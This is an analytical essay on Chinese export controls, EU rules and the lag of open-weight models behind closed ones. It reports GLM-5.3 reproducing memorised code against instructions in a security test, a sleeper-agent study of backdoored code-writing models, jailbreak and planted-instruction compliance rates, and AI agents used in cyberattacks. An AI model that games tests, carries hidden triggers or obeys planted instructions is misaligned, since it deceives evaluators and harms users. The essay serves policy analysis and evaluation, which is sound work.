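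The duty to register a change of control follows from the Manus case. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. China's commerce ministry examined the deal, and the country's top economic planning agency then led a security review that forced the companies to reverse it. Beijing stopped that sale under its power to review investments. Under the final catalogue, a similar sale would need an export licence, and ChinaTalk concludes that moving its headquarters abroad would no longer put a company beyond Chinese jurisdiction.

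The older law did not make clear whether selling a company's shares to foreigners could count as exporting its technology. Some provincial officials thought it could, while others, according to the Mondaq guide, thought so only if the technology itself served as the investment. Announcement No. 48 settles the question for takeovers but is less clear about smaller stakes. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists minority investments among the open questions. Founders could still avoid the rule by starting their company abroad and developing the technology there from the beginning.

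On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained rights to open-source their technology and license it overseas. The companies did not immediately reply to Reuters, and The Next Web could not verify the post (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*). If the post is accurate, officials treat publication as something to register and can process a registration in days. But none of DeepSeek's models had reached 2 trillion parameters by then, so we can't infer from its registration how officials would treat a much larger one.

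### When the draft could become final

The ministries accepted comments on the draft catalogue until 15 November. It was still a draft on 17 November, when Jincheng Tongda & Neal published their analysis, and on 20 November Akin described its scope as unsettled. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

Earlier revisions took about six months to a year. The ministries published one draft in late 2022 and the final catalogue on 21 December 2023. They published another draft in January 2025 and the final revision that July. If the present draft takes as long, the licences will start between April and October 2027. The ministries could move faster this time, since they consulted leading companies in advance.

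The final text may also be milder than the current draft. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2024) found that the ministries narrowed or clarified several advanced-technology entries in the 2022 draft after companies commented on them. The whole catalogue shrank from 164 entries to 134. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, so labs with large models have some reason to publish before the current draft becomes final. ChinaTalk expects this to tempt companies whose next models would exceed the thresholds.

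### What European law exempts

The European Union's AI Act does not require developers to get permission to publish a model, but it gives them duties, some of which it relaxes for open models. Most developers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation for regulators and supply information to companies that build on their models. A developer is exempt from both duties if it publishes the weights, the design of the network and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The developer must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data.

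Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model with free weights does not count as open source if its licence forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to get separate permission. Meta has often released its open-weight models under such licences.

The exemption also excludes models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The threshold is a tenth of the American and Chinese figure. China's largest models, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, are above it, and Mistral Large 3 is close to it on a rough estimate.

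These duties apply to any company that offers a model in the European Union, wherever it is based. A foreign developer can respond by not offering its model there. When Meta published Llama 4 in 2025, companies based in the European Union had no right under its terms to use multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Both published models were multimodal, so the exclusion covered the whole release.

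Mistral therefore needs no licence from the French government or the EU to publish its best model, and the third premise holds more clearly for it than for any leading Chinese lab. But Mistral lacks the computing power to satisfy the first premise for frontier models.

### Two readings of the Chinese draft

On one reading, Beijing is giving itself the power to block model releases but does not intend to use it yet. The top-ten test is broad enough to cover any important model, and officials learn of a release through registration while they can still stop it. The catalogue's history supports this view. China's 2020 entry for personalised recommendations could cover the algorithms of a large part of its internet industry, yet the Mondaq guide reports that few companies applied for a licence. The entry became important when a foreign government tried to force the sale of TikTok. The guide adds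 that officials seem to consider a company's fame, market share and influence on public opinion as well as its technology.

Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson (*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*) that Beijing increasingly regards cyber abilities as strategic assets. In early November, China's planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. Companies that expect closer supervision may hold a model back without an order, so it is hard to distinguish the effect of the draft export ban from commercial decisions such as Alibaba's choice to keep Qwen4-Max closed.

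On the other reading, the licences are routine paperwork that leaves openness intact. The ministry made a point of describing what it would not control, and it told Global Times, in *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, that the measures should support open-source development. It also promised extra help for exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted as a way to share AI with poorer countries. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, has warned against predicting a crackdown. The best evidence so far for this reading is the quick registration of DeepSeek and MiniMax, if the state-affiliated account of it is accurate.

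The two readings lead to the same conclusion about most models. Officials have little reason to stop a lab from publishing a model well behind the frontier, and much to lose if they do, because foreign users choose Chinese models partly for their openness. The readings differ on the rare model that equals something Washington has withheld, especially one that is good at attacking computer systems. No such model has yet tested the ministry's promises or the October registrations.

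Akin notes that the ministries have not released all the details of the automatic licences. If the final rules oblige officials to approve every complete application, the licences will do little to restrain labs. If officials can refuse or delay applications on security grounds, Beijing will be able to stop all its labs from publishing at once, so having many Chinese labs willing to publish will give planners little extra safety. On present evidence, Beijing will probably permit an ordinary strong model, but whether it would permit a Chinese equivalent of Mythos is an open question.

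### Published files and foreign labs

The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious systemic risk. Such an order can remove the weights from the developer's website, but it does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

The Chinese draft avoids this problem by excluding public technology. Kimi K3 has far more than 2 trillion parameters, so Moonshot would have needed a licence under the draft to publish it. But Moonshot released the model in July, and a catalogue that takes effect in 2027 cannot undo that release. Beijing could still stop Moonshot from publishing a successor or sharing the training code and other methods it has kept private.

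No government can directly order a lab in another country to publish a model or keep it private. Meta could go on publishing from California even if Beijing refused every Chinese application. Washington influences Chinese releases mainly through the chips that labs need for their next models. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but fell behind schedule. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the American rule on overseas data centres could delay it until 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule does not affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have downloaded since August.

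## How far published models trail the best closed ones

The fourth premise of the claim that someone abroad will release a strong model anyway is that they will release it in time for the planner's purpose. A lab that is willing and free to publish may still do so too late. Researchers have plenty of past releases from which to estimate the delay, but their estimates range from about two months to ten because they test different abilities and define catching up differently.

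### Measuring the lag

An open-weight model's lag is its release date minus the earliest date on which any closed model matched or beat its score.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The first closed model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 and came out five months earlier, on 18 November 2025. By 23 April, three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released that day, which scores 159.4, almost eight points higher than Kimi K2.6.

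Epoch AI's scores are uncertain. Its range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the central scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Any estimate of the lag therefore depends on how the researcher treats near-ties.

### What Epoch AI found

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was 7 points. At times there was no gap. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, published in July 2024, matched the best closed model's score until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

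Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January to May 2026 and found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points. The increase from three months may mean little, because the earlier estimate's interval includes four months and Epoch AI had changed its method. Epoch AI now takes the best open model available each day and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag therefore grows daily until someone publishes a stronger open model.

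Epoch AI decides whether one model is significantly better than another by recalculating the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It treats the open model as having caught up if that model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

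### Why eight points need not equal four months

The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, an eight-point gap equals almost seven months of progress (8 ÷ 14 × 12), while a four-month gap would be only 4.7 points. Most of the difference comes from the generous treatment of near-ties, which in effect counts an open model as level when it is still about three points behind. The stricter rule gives six months, close to the almost seven from the simple calculation.

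The best score also rises in jumps. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scores 153.5. If no closed model falls between them, closed models first reached 149.9 points in August and 150.1 in November. An open model that scores 150.1 instead of 149.9 therefore trails by three months less, even though the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

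The number of months that each point represents also changes over time. Before September 2024 the best score rose by only 6 points a year, so an 8-point gap would have represented 16 months of progress.

### Whether open models are catching up faster

Other general measures give a similar range. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) applied the *D* − *T* formula to a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the best open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, trailed by 3.4 months. Across the 23 open models that had set a new record among open models, the lag ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months.

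In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to using one set of tests for the whole period, because developers train towards a popular benchmark until most models do well on it and it no longer separates them. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose benchmarks for each, and measure how long an open model took to match an early leader of the era. They conclude that this time halved with each era, which implies about 17 months for the first. The last column below shows each catch-up time divided by the average interval between leading closed releases.

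| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Catch-up time | Interval between closed releases | Catch-up time in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B | About 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

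Open models caught up sooner each time, but closed models were also coming out more often. Open models were still at least as many releases behind in the third era as in the first.

Three cases are also weak evidence of a trend. For the third era, Cloutier and colleagues used Opus 4.5, but they could equally have used GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their tests and took open models six months to match.

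A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and has grown since. For each benchmark, the comparison used a series of threshold scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the delay between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict the SemiAnalysis result, because the comparison averaged over many thresholds instead of following one prominent model in each era.

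Both methods count only gaps that an open model has already closed. In the comparison, for instance, R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview. A planner wants to know how long today's best closed model will stay ahead, but no one can measure that until an open model matches it. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 had 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index and Anthropic's closed Fable 5 had 60. The 3.4-month lag is how far GLM-5.2 trailed an older closed model with a similar score, and it does not show when an open model would reach 60.

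### Public and private tests

The comparison of 17 benchmarks also found that open models lagged further behind on benchmarks whose organisers do not publish the questions. They trailed by roughly eight to ten months on the eight private benchmarks, compared with roughly four to six months on the nine public ones.

The most likely explanation is that developers of open models prepare more intensively for public tests. They can train their models on similar tasks or fail to remove published questions from the training data. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, presumes that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones because they want to appear close behind. He adds that this alone does not explain their success, because the models are strong. Epoch AI cites the same tendency as one reason its four-month figure may be too low.

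A security test of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 shows how a model can score higher by remembering code it has seen before. The testing company Irregular hid weaknesses in open-source programs and had the model look for them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reproduced the original code from memory, which made the changes easier to spot, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model repeatedly output remembered code even when Irregular forbade it. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so memorisation makes scores less reliable in general and doesn't by itself show that published models lag further behind.

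Private benchmarks may exaggerate the lag. Their organisers avoid sending questions to a Chinese developer's own service, since the developer could keep them. They instead rent the open model from another company, which may run it with small errors that lower its score. OpenAI also had access to one of the nominally private benchmarks, which may have helped its models. The true lag on unfamiliar tasks may therefore be somewhat less than eight to ten months, though it is probably still longer than the lag on public benchmarks.

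### Cyber abilities

An average lag can hide large differences between subjects. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a blog post by an AI vendor, calculated the lag on 18 benchmarks. The average stayed just under five months throughout, but the lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags grew moderately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which models interpret photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Open models were about seven months behind on that test in September 2026.

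Governments have paid most attention to the lag in cyberattack abilities. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the two kinds of test it used. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as working out how an unfamiliar program functions or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as the best closed models from February. The second was a set of attacks on simulated networks, which require a model to plan and carry out dozens of steps. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

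DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the main simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking even when new. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model that stops halfway lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

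Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind in AISI's internal tests, so the lag had shortened. But AISI warned that the shorter lag did not show how soon open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April 2026 those two closed models had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had observed.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

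Kimi K3 was the first prominent test of how far published models trail the best closed ones. Moonshot offered it as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish it by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026).

One of its two tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real weaknesses discovered after 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model is told what the weakness is and has to build an attack that uses it. It earns credit for intermediate stages, from making the program crash to reading and changing its memory. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

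Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at cyber tasks. But Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20. This rules out a success rate close to that of the closed models, though Kimi K3 might still succeed occasionally, since a model with a true success rate of 7 per cent would have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing all 41 tasks.

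The other test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the average number of steps is better evidence of the gap.

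A small difference in reliability at each step can produce a large difference in how often a model completes an attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed the attack 10 per cent of the time would succeed at about 93 per cent of individual steps, while one that completed it 65 per cent of the time would succeed at almost 99 per cent.

AISI and CAISI attached several caveats. They called the assessment preliminary, and they could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than other models' scores. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, and a deliberate route to the target. A model that completes it can therefore attack a small, badly defended network once inside, but may not be able to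 attack a well-protected company.

The institutes also switched off the closed models' external safeguards, which customers cannot do. This makes the comparison of ability fairer, but ordinary users would have got less help from those models than the scores imply. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The practical gap was therefore smaller than the measured one for someone with bad intentions and no special access.

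Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the assessment that closed models still lead but the gap is narrowing, and that they are no longer the only models able to break into a weakly defended network unaided. TechInformed reported that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after the assessment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the shortfall. Distilled models tend to do worse on long tasks, which would fit this explanation, but the assessment did not test it.

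### One month later

In August Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which came much closer to the best closed models on the skill Kimi K3 had lacked. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because of that ability. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Kumari also reports that in another of Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 per cent of 100 tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 had managed.

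Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so it benefits from presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But saying that the model nearly matches one of Anthropic's best-known models is poor advertising for Anthropic, which makes the comparison somewhat more credible.

On this one benchmark, the lag behind Mythos Preview was about four months. On Epoch AI's separate index of cyber abilities, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, that gap would put it level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. In a third set of tests, Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 simulated attacks to carry out, and it completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models beginning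 with GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3.

A planner who relied in July on the average lag or Kimi K3's result would have misjudged how soon a published model could build complete attacks on Chrome. An index gives little warning of this, because a model's average score rises gradually while its success rate on a particular dangerous task may stay at zero for several generations and then increase quickly. An index can also overstate a model's abilities. In August Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues had chosen for the agent era, although it had failed the last stage of every ExploitBench task. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their own work.

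### The public and the internal frontier

All these lags start from the date a closed model became available or its developer announced it, and labs usually finish a model well before then. The public frontier is the best model outsiders can use, while the internal frontier is the best model a lab has built, announced or not.

Cloutier and colleagues report that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release by OpenAI. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be about 114 days before it released Fable 5 in June. If an open model matched Fable 5 five months after that release, it would be five months behind the public frontier but almost nine months behind the internal one.

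Open-weight developers also need time to test and prepare their models, so adding the closed lab's release delay to the gap doesn't give a fair comparison of the two labs' research. The sum is still the right figure for a government planner whose rival is already using an unreleased model, because the planner has to wait from the day the rival can use the model until the day someone publishes an equivalent.

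Some models fall between the two frontiers. Mythos Preview was in use from April 2026, but only by organisations that Anthropic had selected. They used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. In May, Google DeepMind announced AI Co-Mathematician, a mathematics system that Epoch AI lists as unreleased and gives no score. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate may understate the true lag because it includes only models with enough public benchmark results.

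Past lags may also be a poor guide to a model that a government withholds completely, because most of the closed models in these studies were on sale and open to distillation for months before an open model matched them. GLM-5.3's result shows that selling a model only to selected customers doesn't guarantee a long delay. But GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in cyber ability, was on general sale from April, so Z.AI didn't need access to Mythos Preview to see what such a model could do. None of these studies includes a case where every lab kept a new ability private.

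### What a few months are worth

How much a lag of four or seven months matters depends on how fast the leading models improve. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated network attack as the best one eighteen months earlier, which is equivalent to doubling about every seven months. If ability doubles every *d* months and an open model is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*d*.

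| Lag | Leader's advantage if ability doubles every 7 months | Leader's advantage if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |
| 7 months | 2-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 10 months | 2.7-fold | 5.7-fold |

The table assumes steady growth, and twice as many steps does not mean twice as much damage. Still, a constant or even shrinking lag doesn't necessarily mean that the two sides are becoming more equal. If the lag fell from seven months to four while the doubling time also fell from seven months to four, the leader would still be twice as capable. On the furniture test, the best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, so if the rise was steady, a model seven months behind would have scored about 36 percentage points lower.

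A lag of a few months matters a great deal to armies or intelligence services that compete directly, because each needs a better model than its rival has at the time. It may matter little to a school that wants a good tutor, since a model that is a few months old can still teach algebra.

The lag gives defenders what AISI calls preparation time. Four to seven months is enough to install updates and replace some old systems, but not to rebuild a hospital's network.

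Once a capable model is public, defenders may have very little time to respond to each new weakness. In October 2026, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to create working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that the developers had published in the source code but not yet delivered to users.

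## What it takes to use published weights

Even a timely release helps only people who can run the model and trust it with their work. This is the fifth premise of the argument that someone abroad will release a strong model anyway. Small models are fairly easy to run. Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, which take up about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits each and fit on a good gaming computer. The published models closest to the withheld American ones are far larger, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 is among the best documented of them.

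### The memory calculation

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill about 20 H200s at 8 bits or 10 at 4 bits. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the company used 4-bit weights in the later stages of training and published them in that form. Users therefore don't have to compress the model themselves, a step that can make a model worse.

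The model's sparse design saves arithmetic by using only 104 billion parameters for each token, but the chips still have to hold all 2.8 trillion in memory because the next token may need different ones.

Real installations need more chips than the calculation suggests. Hyperstack, a cloud company, reports in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) that the file actually takes up 1.56 terabytes, partly because groups of weights come with scaling factors. That fills 12 H200s. But the usual method splits every layer equally among the chips, which works for Kimi K3 with 8, 16 or 32 chips but not 12. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide to one of the programs that run the model, therefore calls for 16 H200s, or 32 to handle more requests. In NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a single copy runs on 32. Newer chips have more memory, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) notes that the model barely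 fits on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300s.

### Working memory, users and cost

The chips also need working memory for the text of each conversation. Hyperstack used 32 of Nvidia's older H100s, which had 2.72 terabytes of memory between them. After loading the weights, the software set aside room for about 140,000 tokens in total and would accept 49 requests at once. At that limit, each request could average fewer than 2,900 tokens, or a few pages. An agent working through a large program needs much more than that.

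Two other companies, the cloud provider Lambda and the Turkish hardware distributor Openzeka (2026), tested Kimi K3 on newer chips.

| Hardware | Tester | Length of each request | Requests at once | Tokens per second for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s | Hyperstack | Short question, 128-token answer | 4 | 3.5 |
| 16 B200s | Lambda | 8,192 tokens in, 2,048 out | 32 | 9.3 |
| 8 B300s | Openzeka | 128 tokens in, 128 out | 32 | 35 |

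Hyperstack's installation ran slowly because H100s cannot do 4-bit arithmetic directly and ordinary network cables linked its four machines. Even at Lambda's speed, a 2,048-token answer takes more than three and a half minutes.

Openzeka also estimated how many people one B300 machine could serve. At 32 simultaneous requests, nine out of ten answers began within a second, and the average answer took 3.65 seconds. If each person spends 45 seconds reading and typing between requests, the machine can serve 32 × (1 + 45/3.65), or about 427 people. Openzeka warns against using this number to plan a real service, because its prompts and answers were so short. Agents don't pause to read, so the machine would serve 32 people if each kept one agent working continuously.

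Renting Hyperstack's 32 chips costs $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. This rate is discounted, and the company can take the machines back when other customers need them. A machine with eight B300s sells for several hundred thousand dollars and draws about 14 kilowatts. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity costs about $18,000 before cooling, so the chips are the main expense.

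Large operators can lower the cost per answer by sharing chips among many customers. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* calculates a cost of ten cents per million tokens for coding agents, probably counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). A ministry could buy that many, but it would need enough work to keep them busy.

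### What else a user needs

To search files, run programs or carry out a long task, a model needs agent software that gives it tools and keeps track of its progress. Much of this software is free, but it has to suit the model. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may become very unstable if the software does not send the model's earlier reasoning back with each new message.

Users also need engineers. One user on Hugging Face could not run Kimi K3 on H200s with vLLM because a fault made each chip load about 130 gigabytes of weights instead of 98. Doubling the number of chips hardly helped, but a different program loaded the same file.

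The user then has to test whether the model can do the intended job, since a good benchmark score does not show that it can do a specific task such as summarising Portuguese tax files. If it can't, the user may want to fine-tune it, which means training it further on selected examples. Ordinary training of all the weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 45 terabytes for Kimi K3, which is the memory of about 320 H200 chips. Other methods use less memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added weights, though the chips still have to hold the whole model.

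Finally, the user needs security staff to protect the installation and people to test and install updates, because the developer cannot fix copies on other people's machines.

| Need | Ministry | Small firm | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest models | Can buy it, after months of procurement | Usually has to rent | Can rent under a false name or use a smaller model |
| Agent software | Free or from a contractor | Free or from the host | Free |
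| Evaluation | Can run its own tests or ask an ally | Tries the model on its own work | Tries it on targets, where most failures cost little |
| Fine-tuning | Feasible with hired specialists | Feasible for small models | Can download a version that someone else has altered |
| Security staff | Has some, but companies pay better | Often one person or none | Needs to hide more than to protect customers |
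| Updates | Has to test and install them itself | Can leave them to the host | Can do without |

A criminal group can start using published weights sooner than a ministry, even with less money. Hyperstack had Kimi K3 running within an hour of setting up its machines, but a tax office cannot use a model on real cases until it has bought hardware, checked the model's errors and decided who is responsible for them. A ministry that plans to fall back on published weights has to do most of this work before it loses its foreign supplier.

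Staff may be harder to find than chips. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes Chinese plans for about 5,000 training places through bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The training would help governments that lack specialists, but it would also tie them more closely to China.

### Why renting brings back dependence

A small firm can avoid most of these costs by renting a published model from a cloud company. CoreWeave, an American provider, offers Kimi K3 this way. If a German hospital group rented it there, an American company would control the machines, even though the weights are public. The US government could order that company to drop its foreign customers, much as it ordered Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from two models. The provider can also raise its prices or stop offering the model.

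Renting from the developer puts the customer's data under Chinese jurisdiction instead. InformationWeek's *China’s DeepSeek Suspects Cyberattack as Chatbot Prompts Security Concerns* reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek's own service stores users' conversations on servers in China.

A rented open model is still easier to replace than a closed one, because another host can load the same file. The hospital group could sign a contract with a second host in Europe in advance. Otherwise, it might have to compete for scarce chips with every other customer that lost access at the same time.

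Woodward and Rogoyski count control over inference among the kinds of sovereignty that dependent states can realistically achieve. That control requires owning the machines or at least having them under domestic law. The machines need not contain American chips, since SGLang also lists a layout for Kimi K3 with 32 Huawei cards. But a ministry that chose that layout would depend on China for both the model and the hardware.

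### What the file may contain

Installing a model can mean running its developer's code. vLLM's launch command for Kimi K3 includes a setting that lets vLLM run code supplied with the model. The machine's owner can inspect that code and keep the machine offline. The owner can also check whether a downloaded file was altered in transit by comparing its digital fingerprint with the one the developer published, but this check does not show what the developer trained the model to do.

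No one can tell by reading Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights whether the model has been trained to misbehave under certain conditions. NVIDIA's description of the model lists its training data and how Moonshot collected them as undisclosed. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody appears to have publicly shown that a Chinese lab has planted anything similar in a published model, but ordinary tests could easily miss it.

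A model can also behave badly in particular situations without anyone intending it. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious weaknesses in 19 per cent of tests, and in 27 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably a side effect of training R1 to follow the Chinese government's political line. An irrelevant detail in the prompt changed the quality of the code, which matters more to an owner than the cause.

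Safeguards are easy to lose as well. Once someone shares a version without them, others can misuse it without removing any safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards by accident. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its customer records should therefore repeat its safety tests afterwards.

### What government evaluations found

CAISI, the American institute that later helped test Kimi K3, carried out the most detailed public government evaluation of these risks. In September 2025 it compared American models with DeepSeek's, whose downloaded weights it ran on its own servers. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When CAISI used a common method of bypassing safeguards,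 R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. CAISI wasn't using DeepSeek's website, so the bias must have come from the weights rather than a filter on the service. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but much less in English, so a ministry should test a model in every language its staff will use.

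CAISI is part of a government that wants other countries to buy American AI, and its figures for DeepSeek are more than a year old. The weaknesses it found are still worth testing for in newer models, especially since Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the 2026 assessment.

Users can reduce censorship they know about. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had trained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. It could do this because R1's weights were published, which also lets criminals remove safeguards. Hidden behaviour is harder to train away, because users don't know what to look for.

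### Firms and governments that use the models

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen that year. Both wanted an inexpensive model they could adapt, and neither needed the best model in the world. Cloud companies published instructions for Kimi K3 within days of its release. This suggests they expected paying customers, but it does not show how many organisations now depend on the model.

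### Attackers that use the models

The clearest evidence of misuse comes from CrowdStrike, which in October 2026 found attacks in at least 14 countries. A group with links to China, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, began using an agent program called ARTEX on 17 October. Over the next 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence firms. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had got into nine of the organisations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). ARTEX relied mostly on a DeepSeek model but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

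A human operator chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions, and the agents used familiar methods. The main change was that a few people could handle more targets. CrowdStrike, quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, concluded that such tools would let "small teams" expand their attacks quickly. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. That much text would cost $140 at the rate SemiAnalysis calculated for Kimi K3, ten cents per million tokens.

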